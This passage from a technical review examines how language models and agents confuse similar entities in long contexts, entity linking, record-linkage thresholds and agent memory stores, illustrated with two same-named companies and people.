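MRCR scores are often not comparable. Mai and Attia found that Google's published results for Gemini 2.0 came from an internal version of the benchmark that outside researchers couldn't use. When they ran OpenAI's public version, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 per cent, far below the 57.2 per cent OpenAI announced. OpenAI's figure was for two needles, while Mai and Attia's set includes harder items, since their sample question asks for the sixth riddle about cars. They also used only 100 questions, so the four-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the top model in their table is too small to mean much.

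Others vary the task further. Peng and colleagues average the results for two, four and eight needles, while Huang and colleagues use eight needles and exact matching. The name also varies. *OpenAI MRCR*, a page in the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, expands the acronym as "Memory-Recall with Contextual Retrieval". To compare two scores, a reader needs to know the test version, number of needles, range of lengths, scoring rule and thinking setting for each.

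### Does length cause the errors, or similarity?

A longer file usually contains more entities, and more of them will resemble each other. If a model makes more mistakes on a longer file, the cause could be the length or the resemblance. The difference matters because splitting the file helps with length but doesn't help the model distinguish two people with the same name on the same page.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) separated the two in a study of 18 models. It kept the question and the needle the same and added only irrelevant text, and accuracy fell as the input grew. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells retrieval technology, which lets developers give a model short extracts instead of whole files, but the study's design is sound. The models are from 2025, so error rates will have changed since.

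Chroma then added rivals to the needle. The question was about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The four rivals were:

- the best advice from a college professor
- the worst advice from the college classmate
- the best advice from a classmate in high school
- advice from the college classmate that the author no longer thinks is the best

A single rival lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. In one setting, the third rival lowered accuracy the most. If Chroma numbered the rivals in the order listed here, the third is the high-school classmate, a different person described by the same noun as the correct one. The professor, also a different person but described by a different noun, lowered it less. This is close to an experiment on the similarity of names, but it uses only one needle, and the sentences also differ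 in other ways.

When the Claude models failed, they tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a contract review, a missing answer means a few minutes of checking, but a wrong one could lead someone to send a claim to the wrong company.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies several kinds of difficulty separately from length. In one task, a model receives a list of random strings about 128,000 tokens long and has to find five in a row in alphabetical order. With ordinary words, "bird, cart, door, fork, lamp" would be a correct answer. The researchers then planted eight decoys, each with one pair in the wrong order, such as "bird, door, cart, fork, lamp". Strong models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on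 several of the simple tasks, but accuracy generally fell sharply as the researchers added difficulty. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the decoys were scattered through the list or placed next to the answer, even though the amount of text was the same.

A further test divided the list into 20 shorter ones, and the model had to return a run from within a single list. The decoys were perfectly ordered runs that started at the end of one list and finished at the start of the next. An agent has a similar problem when its context window contains two adjacent contracts and it has to avoid attaching a clause from one to the firm in the other. This test is probably the closest in this section to measuring conflation, although it contains no entities.

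The wording of the question mattered too. In a simpler task, most models did much worse when asked to find *all* the sequences that met a condition than when asked to find one, even though only one existed, so the right answer was the same. Opus 4.6 was the exception and did much better when asked for all. A model could therefore have quite different error rates on "Find a contract that Anna Berg signed" and "Find every contract that Anna Berg signed" with the same file. Jain and Velingker limited most responses to 16,000 tokens, so some models may have failed because they ran out of tokens before checking every candidate.

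Huang and colleagues measured how different skills hold up as inputs grow from 8,000 tokens to a million. They averaged each skill's score over that range, weighting each interval by its length, so the last doubling, from 512,000 tokens to a million, carries about half the weight. On eight-needle MRCR, GPT-5.2 averaged 88 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 47 over the full range, which implies an average of roughly 42 beyond 128,000 tokens. On tasks that require learning a rule from examples in the input, it still averaged 98 over the full range. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed much the same pattern.

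Longer inputs therefore make models much worse at finding one exact item among near-copies, but hardly any worse at learning from many similar examples. Part of this difference may come from the method, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window. That cut can remove the poem a model has to copy, while a model that loses half its examples can still learn the rule from the rest.

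Ravulapalli and Chadha's lists of names and tasks showed that competition between entities causes errors even in very short texts. MRCR could extend their test to long inputs, because an evaluator can compare two, four and eight needles at the same length. A reviewer of the Halden file would most like to know how the similarity between two names affects errors, but none of these experiments varies that similarity alone.

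### Reading a score when names matter

A low score on MRCR at the length of the buyer's own files is a useful warning, particularly if those files contain several versions of the same document. A high score removes only one reason for concern, because MRCR doesn't test whether the model can connect "the Supplier" on page 14 with its definition on page 1. Scores on book questions are somewhat more relevant because books refer to characters by pronouns and descriptions as well as names, but few novels contain a pair like the two Haldens.

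Rankings also change with length. In ATLAS, 20 of the 26 models changed position when the range grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. A model's score at a million tokens is therefore a poor basis for choosing one for a 60,000-token file.

A small test on the buyer's own material can fill the largest gap. The evaluator prepares a short and a long version of the Halden file, then makes a copy of each in which the British company is called Brightwater Shipping Ltd. throughout. All other facts and the 100 questions about which company owes what stay the same. The text added to the long versions should mention neither company. The results below are invented.

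| Wrong answers out of 100 | 10,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Second company is Brightwater Shipping Ltd | 1 | 4 |
| Second company is Halden Metals Trading Ltd | 9 | 30 |

In this case, length alone adds 3 errors and similar names alone add 8, but together they add 29. Giving the agent shorter extracts would cut the errors from 30 to 9, which is still too many for a file used to decide who gets paid. The buyer would also have to make the names easier to tell apart, for example by writing C1 or C2 after each mention before the agent reads the file.

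The evaluator should read the wrong answers as well as count them. If the model gives the British company's penalty when asked about the Norwegian one, that could be a substitution or the result of a conflation, and a follow-up question about how many companies are in the file can help separate the two. A total that omits the agreement with "the Supplier" points to a split. To find genericization, the evaluator has to let the model write freely, for instance by asking for a one-line note to a colleague who hasn't seen the file, and then check whether the note specifies which Halden is meant.

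## Linking mentions to a registry of known entities

A buyer who wants C1 or C2 written after every mention of a Halden company needs an entity linker, a program that finds each mention, lists the registry entries it might refer to, and then either chooses one or decides that the entity isn't in the registry. Each step can fail in two opposite ways.

| Step | How it can conflate the two firms | How it can split one firm |
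|---|---|---|
| Find the mention | It marks only "Halden Metals" in "Halden Metals Trading Ltd", which then matches C1 | It misses "the Supplier", and a later program opens a new entry under that name |
| List candidates | A search for "Halden" returns only C1, although the contract is British | A search for "HM AS" returns nothing, so the agent opens a new entry |
| Choose one | It picks C1 for "Halden" because C1 appears more often in the file | The registry has an old duplicate of C1, and the linker uses both |
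| Declare "no entry" | It fails to do so for an unlisted firm, Halden Logistics, and links it to C1 | It does so for "Halden Metals A/S", a variant spelling of C1 |

A single wrong link is a substitution. It leads to a conflation once the agent files the British company's facts under C1.

Finding more mentions doesn't always raise a linker's score. In *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models*, Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for mentions that their trained linker had missed, and the average score over eight test sets fell from 61.7 to 55.7. They suspect that the test sets differ in which mentions they count. A buyer of a linker also has to decide in advance which mentions count, such as whether "the Parties" in a contract needs links as well as the names.

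### Language models as selectors

VERBALIZED, a trained linker, turns a mention and its context into one list of numbers and each entity's description into another. It picks the entity whose numbers are closest to the mention's. The same numbers have to work both for searching a huge registry and for telling very similar entities apart.

*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) separates these two jobs. A search method retrieves 16 candidates from Wikipedia. A language model then reads the passage, with the mention marked, and each candidate's title and description. It answers with a candidate's number or "None of the candidates". The paper tests three search methods: Wikipedia's search engine, a standard keyword formula called BM25, and VERBALIZED. Of the four models used without further training, GPT-5.4-mini had the best average with every search method. The table gives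 its F1 scores.

| Method | Average of nine test sets | Rare entity, distinctive name | Less famous namesake | More famous namesake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERBALIZED alone | 82.3 | 98.2 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Wikipedia search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 82.2 | 97.2 | 59.7 | 79.6 |
| BM25, then GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3 | 97.8 | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| VERBALIZED search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |

With the same search method, letting the language model choose adds about six points on average and more than 17 on namesakes. BM25 does nearly as well without any training, but it searched a ready-made dictionary of names and the entities they can stand for. Wikipedia's search engine, which had no such dictionary, found the right entity more often than BM25 (93.3 per cent against 90.4), but its final score was four points lower. The researchers think this is because its lists contained too many vague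 or unhelpful candidates. A registry with duplicates and half-empty entries would probably cause the same problem.

The model also made mistakes when the right entry was on the list. In several football match reports, it linked "England" to the country instead of the national team. A model reading the Halden file could similarly favour the firm that appears more often. GPT-5.4-mini is far from the strongest model of late 2026, and a stronger one may choose better from the list, but it still couldn't choose an entry that the search left out.

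### Reasoning only about the hard mentions

Running a large language model on every mention takes a lot of computation, and many mentions are easy to link. Li, Galimov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking*, built ARTER, a system that handles the easy ones with ReFinED, a trained linker that needs less computation. ARTER scores the top ten candidates on their fit with the context, their similarity to the mention's wording, their similarity to the other candidates, and a small language model's confidence in them. A classifier uses these scores to predict whether ReFinED will get the mention wrong. When it predicts an error, a larger model receives 30 candidates and some worked examples, and reasons step by step before choosing.

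The classifier sent 33 to 50 per cent of the mentions to the larger model, which cut token use by about 58 per cent. Li and colleagues report gains over ReFinED of up to 4.5 points, but they take the best language model for each test set. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, ARTER's accuracy averages 83.3 per cent over the six sets, the same as sending every mention to Claude and less than a point above ReFinED's 82.5. The larger model's reasoning helped most on news and lowered accuracy on Wikipedia articles, which ReFinED had trained on.

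ReFinED still got about 11 per cent of the "easy" mentions wrong, and no later step checks them. A buyer with a registry can be stricter and treat every name that two entries share as hard. "Halden" and "Anna Berg" would then always get the more careful treatment, whatever the lightweight linker's confidence score.

### Rare, new and same-named entities

Rarity alone has little effect on linking scores. All the methods in Polat and colleagues' comparison scored above 95 on rarely mentioned entities with distinctive names, so a guarantor with an unusual name should be easy to link even if it appears only once. Scores are much lower for an entity that shares its name with a more famous one.

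A keyword search can find a newly added entity as soon as the search index includes it, whereas a trained search method may also need retraining. If the entity is not yet in the registry, the linker has to recognise that no entry fits, and language models are not good at this. In the BM25 test, the right entity was absent from the candidate list for 9.6 per cent of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini answered "None of the candidates" in only about 45 per cent of those cases and chose a wrong entity in the rest. About a quarter of its "None" answers were also wrong. Counting the correct "None" answers as successes raises its score from 86.3 to 90.7, but only because this measure is more generous.

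In those cases, the entity was in Wikipedia and the search had missed it. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) covers entities in historical documents that have no entry. On Swedish texts, the language model recognised that an entity had no entry only 18 per cent of the time and otherwise linked it to an existing one. Asking separately whether the entity had an entry usually helped. But in a set of commentaries on classical texts, where only 2.4 per cent of the entities lacked an entry, this produced too many false "no entry" answers. In the Halden file, linking an unlisted entity to an existing entry would attach Halden Logistics to C1, and false "no entry" answers would create duplicates of C1. An evaluator should therefore estimate how many unlisted entities the file contains before choosing the prompt.

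### Adding up the evidence for two records

Record matching often has to work with database fields alone. The classic method comes from Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two records describe the same entity. Typing errors and changes of address lower it.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if they describe different entities, which is a matter of coincidence.

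A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) bits of evidence. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing.

Suppose the payment system and the contracts database each have an Anna Berg in Oslo, but with different birth dates.

| Field | Result | m | u | Evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log₂(0.95/0.01) = 6.57 |
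| City | agrees | 0.9 | 0.2 | log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 |
| Birth date | disagrees | 0.98 | 0.003 | log₂(0.02/0.997) = −5.64 |
| Total | | | | 3.10 |

A total of 3.1 bits multiplies the odds of a match by 2^3.1, or about 8.6. The prior odds are low, because most pairs of records in two databases describe different people. If one pair in 1,000 is a true match, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The final odds are then 8.6/999 = 0.0086, and the probability of a match is 0.0086/1.0086, or about 0.9 per cent. The two records almost certainly describe different women, even though the total evidence is positive.

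If the birth dates had agreed, the probability would be 99.3 per cent. If one record had no birth date, the probability would be 30 per cent, which is far too low to act on but shouldn't be dismissed.

The chance of a coincidental match also depends on the name. Fellegi and Sunter give agreement on a rare name more weight than agreement on a common one. If only one in 10,000 pairs of different people shared a name, agreement on it would have a weight of 13.2 bits instead of 6.57.

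Adding the bits is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true matches and among non-matches. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, the project page for a free record-matching program, warns that city and postcode are almost perfectly correlated. Adding a postal district to the table with the same m and u as the city would raise the calculated probability from 0.9 to 3.7 per cent, even though it would repeat the same evidence. Splink is also not designed for tables whose only column is a company name, so it would be a poor way to separate the Haldens by name alone.

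### Language models compared with rules

Language models can compare records as well. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources, checking their answers against decisions by professional analysts. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their national identity numbers and fathers' names differ, but the rule-based program that OpenSanctions used gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

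GPT-4o reached an F1 of 99.0, against 91.3 for the rules. The gap is more informative than the scores themselves, because a third of the pairs are automatic matches and a program that always answered "same" would score 87. The rules produced false matches in 14 per cent of all pairs but missed almost no true matches, since OpenSanctions prefers to catch every possible match and have analysts review them. Claude Opus 4.5 produced false matches in 0.6 per cent and missed matches in 6.1 per cent. Language models tended to miss matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and sometimes treated a small typing error as proof that two names referred to different entities.

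The default prompt in this test had the model answer "same" unless it found a contradiction. That suits sanctions records, which typically have about five fields filled in. It would be a bad instruction for a note containing only the name "Anna Berg", because the note has no other details that could contradict a match.

### Thresholds when a false merge costs more

Suppose the only choices are to merge two records or keep them apart. Let p be the probability of a match, F the cost of a false merge and M the cost of a missed one. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping the records apart has an expected cost of p × M. Merging is cheaper when

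p > F / (F + M)

If a false merge is 20 times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold for merging is a probability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. With prior odds of 1 to 999, reaching it takes 14.3 bits of evidence. The name and city in the Anna Berg records provide 8.7 bits, so merging the records would also require a matching birth date or equally strong evidence.

Besides linking or rejecting a possible match, one can usually look for more information. In *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, Tepping (1968) worked out the thresholds for a magazine publisher's subscriber list. The publisher's staff put the cost of a false link at $6.01 and of a missed link at $2.59. With only two choices, the formula above would give a threshold of 0.70. Because the publisher could also check doubtful cases for about a dollar or less, it was best to link outright only above 0.92 and reject only below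 0.19. Between those limits, the publisher would make a temporary decision and seek more information.

Quick checks therefore raise the level of confidence an agent should have before merging entries automatically. An agent that can open the signature page of a contract in a few seconds has little reason to merge two entries when it is only 80 per cent sure they refer to the same person. Tepping admits that estimating the harm from errors is often a matter of judgement, but finds even rough guesses extremely useful.

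Fellegi and Sunter also have a middle category of "possible links", but they start from error rates instead of how harmful each mistake is. The user sets the highest acceptable rates of false links and missed links, and the rule leaves as few pairs as possible for people to review. This is easier to use when nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake, although someone still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

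### Matches that chain together

Programs usually compare records in pairs and then group them. The simplest way to group them is *transitive closure*, which puts A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C. This is sound if matching records always refer to the same entity, but programs match records that look similar enough, so a group can contain records of different entities.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record has only the name. It matches the Portland record with a score of 0.91 and the Seattle record with 0.88, because it has no address or phone number that could conflict with theirs. The program then merges all three without ever comparing Portland with Seattle. A payment record that says just "Halden" could join C1 and C2 in the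 same way. If C1 had 40 records and C2 had 30, that one record would create 1,200 false pairs between them.

To prevent this, Pavani and colleagues first attach each record only to its best match. Before merging two groups, they compare up to three typical records from each, and a single clear mismatch blocks the merge. The table shows F1 over pairs of records.

| Data | No chaining | Chaining | Chaining with checks |
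|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, scientific references | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| MusicBrainz, 194,000 music records | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV, 5 million records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining helps a lot when an entity has many records that each resemble some of the others but not all, as in Cora, but it made the results much worse on the two largest datasets. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when the precision of the unchained groups is above 0.9. In their own results, however, chaining lowered the F1 score on the settlements dataset by 12 points, even though precision without it was 0.994. The checks are the safer default, though they didn't fix the results on MusicBrainz.

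An evaluator can look for wrong links in a chain of matches without labeled data by having the matching program score the pairs that the chain links only indirectly. In *TransClean* (2025), 213,000 predicted matches implied another 69,000, and the program rejected 48,500 of those when it compared them directly. A reviewer can then check the chains behind the rejected pairs, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which link is wrong.

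### Entries that grow

When a model compares a new record with a whole registry entry, instead of with one record at a time, false matches can become more common as the entry grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, showed language models verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same legal entity. The records gave only names and locations, and the researchers used hidden registration numbers as the answer key. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it as a match 0.5 per cent of the time after seeing one verified record, but 24.5 per cent after seeing 16. In six open models, the false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

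The extra records do contain useful information, and with them Sonnet accepted 71 per cent of true matches, up from 11 per cent. But most of the change in the open models came from accepting matches on weaker evidence. When the researchers made the models strict enough to bring false matches back to the original rate, only one of the six clearly found more true matches than it had with a single record. A long entry contains more words that an unrelated entity's name might resemble. Repeating one record 16 times, which adds no new words, had almost no such effect.

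One false merge also makes the next more likely. Qwen2.5-32B accepted a record from an intruding company 31 per cent of the time when the entry held four correct records, and 55 per cent of the time when one of the four was already the intruder's. So after one British invoice is wrongly added to C1's entry, another may be more likely to be added.

These error rates are much higher than those on the sanctions lists, probably because a name and a town give so little information about which company is meant. For Czech and Bulgarian companies, a single record with its full address was usually enough to identify the firm, and false matches didn't rise with the size of the entry. For records like the French ones, Han, Xu and colleagues recommend using labelled examples to set a model threshold that reaches the required precision.

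### What a private registry needs

Linkers built on Wikipedia get a lot of help from it. Its unique titles make entities easier to identify, as Vollmers and colleagues point out, and language models have learned about the people in it. When the researchers had Llama 3 expand short names before linking, for example from "Angelina" to "Angelina Jolie", the score on a set of highly ambiguous names rose from 50.0 to 70.6. A model can't do this for either Anna Berg, because it has learned nothing about them. It might expand "Halden" to "Halden Metals AS", which looks like a legal name but would be a guess.

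The private registry has to supply this knowledge itself. Each alias needs a note of where it applies, since "the Supplier" can mean C1 in one contract and C2 in another. An alias that two entries share, such as "Halden", should never be enough on its own to make a link. Roles and relationships need dates. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) includes a false merge of two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart, which checking their dates could have caught.

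Some facts should overrule any similarity score. For instance, the program should refuse to merge two records with different company registration numbers, however alike the names are. In Pavani and colleagues' restaurant data, such vetoes raised purity, a measure of how rarely a group of records mixes entities, from 53 to 84 per cent. The registration numbers have to be reliable, because a typing error in one would split a firm's records between groups. Records with few fields need a higher similarity threshold for merging than full ones. On the MusicBrainz data, that change alone raised purity from 78 to 86 per cent.

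The registry also needs a written definition of what counts as one entity. Two restaurants in a food court may share an address and a phone number, and only someone who knows the business can tell that they are separate. In the Halden file, each legal person keeps its own entry, even if two firms share an office and a switchboard. When a mention fits no entry, the agent should open a provisional one and wait to decide whether to merge it until the file contains a registration number or other strong evidence.

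## Identity errors in agent memory stores

A memory store is a registry that the agent writes for itself. As it works, the agent decides which entry each new fact belongs to, and usually nobody checks. A wrong link in a store can do more harm than one in a single contract, because every later session that looks up the same person may rely on it.

### From conversation to prompt

Suppose the buyer tells the agent in the second session, "Anna has moved our price call to Thursday at 10." Anna is the director, and the store already lists the call for Tuesday. The new fact passes through several steps before it can affect a later answer.

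| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write the fact down | "Anna Berg, director: price call on Thursday at 10" | The note keeps "Anna" and loses "director" |
| Match the person | The store files it under P1 | The store files it under P2 |
| Match the attribute | The new time replaces Tuesday | Both times stay, or the new one replaces the time of another call |
| Retrieve | A question about the call brings back the director's fact | The auditor's call comes back as well |
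| Build the prompt | The model sees one call time and whose it is | The model sees two times, both labelled "Anna Berg" |

Stores differ most in how they match the person. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe Hindsight, a store developed partly by the company Vectorize.io. A language model turns each conversation into two to five short narratives, works out whom the pronouns refer to, and lists the people and organisations involved. Hindsight then scores each mention m against every entity e it already knows and picks the highest:

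score(m, e) = α × name similarity + β × co-occurrence + γ × closeness in time

Co-occurrence is high if the entity has appeared with the same other entities before. Closeness in time is high if the entity appeared recently. The weights α, β and γ set how much each kind of evidence counts.

The two Anna Bergs get the same score for name similarity, so the other two terms determine the result. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new note reads, "Anna Berg sent her audit findings to Halden Metals AS." All the numbers here are invented.

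| Candidate | Name | Co-occurrence | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director, mentioned yesterday | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.92 |
| Auditor, mentioned a month ago | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.72 |

The formula picks the director, although any reader would take "audit findings" to point to the auditor, because it has no term for the content of the sentence. As published, it also returns the highest-scoring existing entity, however low its score, so a store needs a separate threshold for opening a new entry.

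A wrong match then affects both search and summaries. Hindsight links all narratives about the same entity and follows those links when it searches. It also has a model summarize each entity from the linked narratives, so the auditor's findings would end up in the director's summary. The original narratives remain in the store with their own identifiers and dates, so an operator who noticed the mistake could move the misfiled narrative and have the summary rewritten.

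H-Mem, another store, looks for an exact match before a fuzzy one, and keeps aliases and a record of where facts came from. This order works well for "Halden Metals AS", but an exact match on "Anna Berg" is no evidence of which woman is meant. The record of sources would let someone check the link later.

Other stores leave more to a language model. Mem0 extracts short facts and has a model add, update or delete entries. In A-MEM the model writes linked notes, and in StructMem it builds a graph of entities and relations. A model can take "audit findings" into account, but when its decision is wrong, the operator has no weight or threshold to adjust.

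### Scoring the prompt before the model answers

Most memory tests score only the final answer. A model can answer correctly even when the store has also returned an outdated value or a namesake's value, so these tests can miss the store's error. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) instead scores the block of facts the store adds to the prompt. It defines a block as clean if it contains the current value for the right person, no old value, and no namesake's value.

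The main test uses simulated work messages about details such as meeting times, rooms and deadlines, some of which change up to four times. Each of the 1,200 queries is an unfinished message, such as "the standup with Alex is at", and the store may return up to six facts for each. In 223 queries, the first name matches more than one person who has a value for the requested attribute.

Each of the store's *update keys* names one attribute of one entity, such as the director's price call, and a new value with the same key retires the old one. With correct keys, none of the 1,200 prompts contained an old value, compared with 70.3 per cent when the store ignored the keys. The test revises a large share of its facts, 80 per cent. When the results were reweighted so that 70 per cent of facts never change, 60 per cent of prompts were clean without keys and 88 per cent with them.

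Keys don't help with namesakes. In the store with correct keys, 145 prompts (12.1 per cent) contained a fact about another person with the same name. All of them came from the 223 ambiguous queries, the only ones where a mix-up was possible, so the error rate for those queries was 65 per cent. In 94 of the 145, the right fact ranked first and the namesake's ranked lower, so an evaluator who looked only at the top result would have passed them.

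Oddly, the store without keys returned a namesake's fact in only 0.4 per cent of prompts. This is probably because outdated facts about the right person filled the six places, and removing them with keys made room for the namesake's facts. A team that removes outdated facts should therefore measure wrong-person errors again afterwards.

The search method mattered less. Keyword search using the names of the people in the conversation returned a fact about a namesake in 12.8 per cent of prompts. Semantic search did so in 16.4 per cent, which isn't surprising when two people have the same kind of meeting.

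### Choosing between namesakes

To reduce these errors, Deng and Sinchaisri estimate which person an ambiguous name refers to. They call the result an *entity posterior*, a probability for each candidate. Each candidate e first gets a score:

ψ(e) = 1 × (1 if e is in the conversation, otherwise 0) + 1 × (share of the participants' links that lead to e) + 0.25 × 2^(−d/30)

The second term uses a graph of who appears with whom. If several people are taking part, their shares are added together. In the third term, d is the number of days since the store last recorded a fact about e, so this term halves every 30 days. The scores then become probabilities:

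P(e) = exp(ψ(e)/0.5) / Σ exp(ψ(e′)/0.5), where the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose the buyer is writing to a colleague, Lars, and mentions "Anna". The director accounts for 60 per cent of the total weight of Lars's links in the graph, and the auditor for 10 per cent. The latest fact about the director is 30 days old, and the latest about the auditor is from today.

- Director: ψ = 0 + 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725
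- Auditor: ψ = 0 + 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.35

The director's probability is e^1.45 / (e^1.45 + e^0.7) = 4.26 / 6.28, or 68 per cent. The store keeps the facts about her and those that concern neither woman, and drops the facts about the auditor.

The posterior cut wrong-person prompts from 12.1 to 3.2 per cent. The table compares it with simpler rules. "Third parties" is the percentage of prompts containing the current value when the query was about someone outside the conversation. In the hard cases, two people with the same first name have the same kind of appointment, and identically worded messages about them arrive on the same day.

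| Rule | Wrong person | Clean | Third parties | Clean in hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 87.7 | 98.5 | 0 |
| Keep only facts about the person in the conversation | 0 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Drop facts scoring under 70% of the top one | 0.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 90.8 |
| Entity posterior | 3.2 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 100 |

The strictest rule scores very well on the main test only because those queries are about the person the user is writing to. It would be useless for a message asking Lars about Anna. The simple cutoff beats the posterior on the main test and needs no graph, but it leaves a namesake's fact in the prompt in 9.2 per cent of the hard cases. Deng and Sinchaisri also had a small language model choose the person. It gave clean prompts 93.1 per cent of the time, against 96.9 per cent for the posterior on the same queries, and occasionally took about two seconds.

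A probability of 68 per cent is a poor basis for deciding who may see a confidential price, though it may be good enough for suggesting the next words of a message. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that their rules only rank facts, and that a system that must never disclose one person's facts to another also needs an explicit access rule.

### When the store has no answer

The hard cases included 60 requests whose answer wasn't in the store. For these, every rule in the table returned another person's value of the right type. Only an extra check prevented this, by returning nothing unless a retrieved fact gave the requested attribute for a sufficiently probable person. It abstained on all 60 requests and on only 0.2 per cent of the answerable ones in the main test. But it relies on a fixed list of six attributes. A version without the list abstained on none of the 60 and on 15.8 per cent of the answerable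 ones.

Deng and Sinchaisri then gave some of the prompts to two small language models to see whether the errors reached the generated text. On the main test, 30 of 240 prompts contained a namesake's fact, but one model wrote it in only three completions and the other in four. In the hard cases, the models wrote the namesake's value about a third of the time, whether or not the store used the posterior. With the posterior, the errors occurred in the third of requests that had no answer in the store.

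Facts about a namesake therefore cause errors mostly when the right fact is missing. If the prompt has both the director's number and the auditor's, clearly labelled, even a small model usually picks correctly. But if the auditor's number was never stored, the model may give out the director's number as the auditor's. Stronger models would probably notice this more often, but these results are a good reason to test a store with questions whose answers it doesn't contain.

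### Two people stored under one name

The posterior needs at least two candidates to choose between. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten conversations from LoCoMo, a widely used dataset for testing long-conversation memory, into one store. Three of the conversations have a speaker called John, and the store reduced each of these speakers to the same string, "john". This merged the three speakers into one entity, so the posterior had only one candidate.

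For questions from those three conversations, 54.3 per cent of prompts contained a fact from the conversation of a different speaker with the same first name. Keeping only facts about the people in the conversation reduced the share to 30.1 per cent. Using the graph to favour facts from related contexts removed many irrelevant lines, but the name confusion remained as common as before.

The scorer could tell the Johns apart because every fact had a label identifying its source conversation. The store could have included that label in its identifiers too. The Halden file would be worse because the two women share a full name, so a store that uses names as identifiers would merge them as soon as it recorded the second.

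LoCoMo tests for this problem only when its conversations share a store. If each conversation has its own, facts about two people named John are never stored together, so a high score is no evidence that the store can separate them. The shared-store version measures only whether the wrong facts appeared. Because the store returned the correct answer in only 7.8 per cent of prompts, the test can't measure how often the confusion would have changed an answer.

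### Updates that replace the wrong fact

Update keys can fail in two ways. In a missed merge, the old and new times for the price call get different keys, so both stay visible. In a false merge, a new fact gets the key of a different attribute and retires a value that is still correct. Deng and Sinchaisri introduced both errors deliberately. The table gives percentages of queries.

| Errors introduced | Clean | Old value in the prompt | Current value no longer active |
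|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% missed merges | 57.9 | 37.0 | 0 |
| 20% false merges | 55.3 | 19.3 | 22.5 |

Missed merges and false merges lower the share of clean prompts by similar amounts, but false merges are harder to recover from. After a missed merge, the right value is still active, and a model can often choose it by its date. After a false merge, the search no longer returns the right value, and nothing in the prompt indicates that anything is missing.

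This explains an unexpected result from Deng and Sinchaisri, who compared four open language models (3 to 14 billion parameters) with a simple rule. The rule assigns a key only if a sentence contains a known name, a known attribute word and a value of the right type. On reworded messages, the rule found 80.7 per cent of the keys and the models found 98.0 to 99.6 per cent. Yet the rule gave clean prompts for 78.1 per cent of queries, compared with only 56.0 to 64.4 per cent for the models.

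The rule missed 245 of the 1,268 messages but never misfiled one. The models missed between 5 and 25 and misfiled between 13 and 93. They put every misfiled message under the wrong attribute of the right entity, for example by treating a change of room as a change of meeting time. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that models confuse people when they update a store, but it does show that a store can lose an answer about the right person without any sign of the loss.

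Some fault besides misfiling must also have removed current values. The best of the four models misfiled only 13 messages. Each misfiled message could remove at most two current values, the one it replaced and its own if a later message replaced it. No value had more than two queries, so the 13 mistakes could spoil at most 52 of the 720 queries, but about 160 more queries had lost their current value than under the rule.

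Letting a model decide directly what to replace didn't solve the problem. In an imitation of Mem0's method, a model looked at the five facts most similar to each new fact and chose what to do with the new one. Between 29.2 and 59.6 per cent of prompts were clean, depending on the model.

Even when a store files facts correctly, it can miss the current value if its keys are too broad. When the store treated one person's "standup" and "sync" as a single meeting, it found the current value only half the time. An old message that arrives late can also replace a newer value. Delivering 30 per cent of the sequences out of order lowered the share of clean prompts by 13 points for this reason, and ordering by the date stated in the message fixed the problem. The same error would occur in the Halden review if someone scanned a 2023 amendment after the agent had read the one from 2025.

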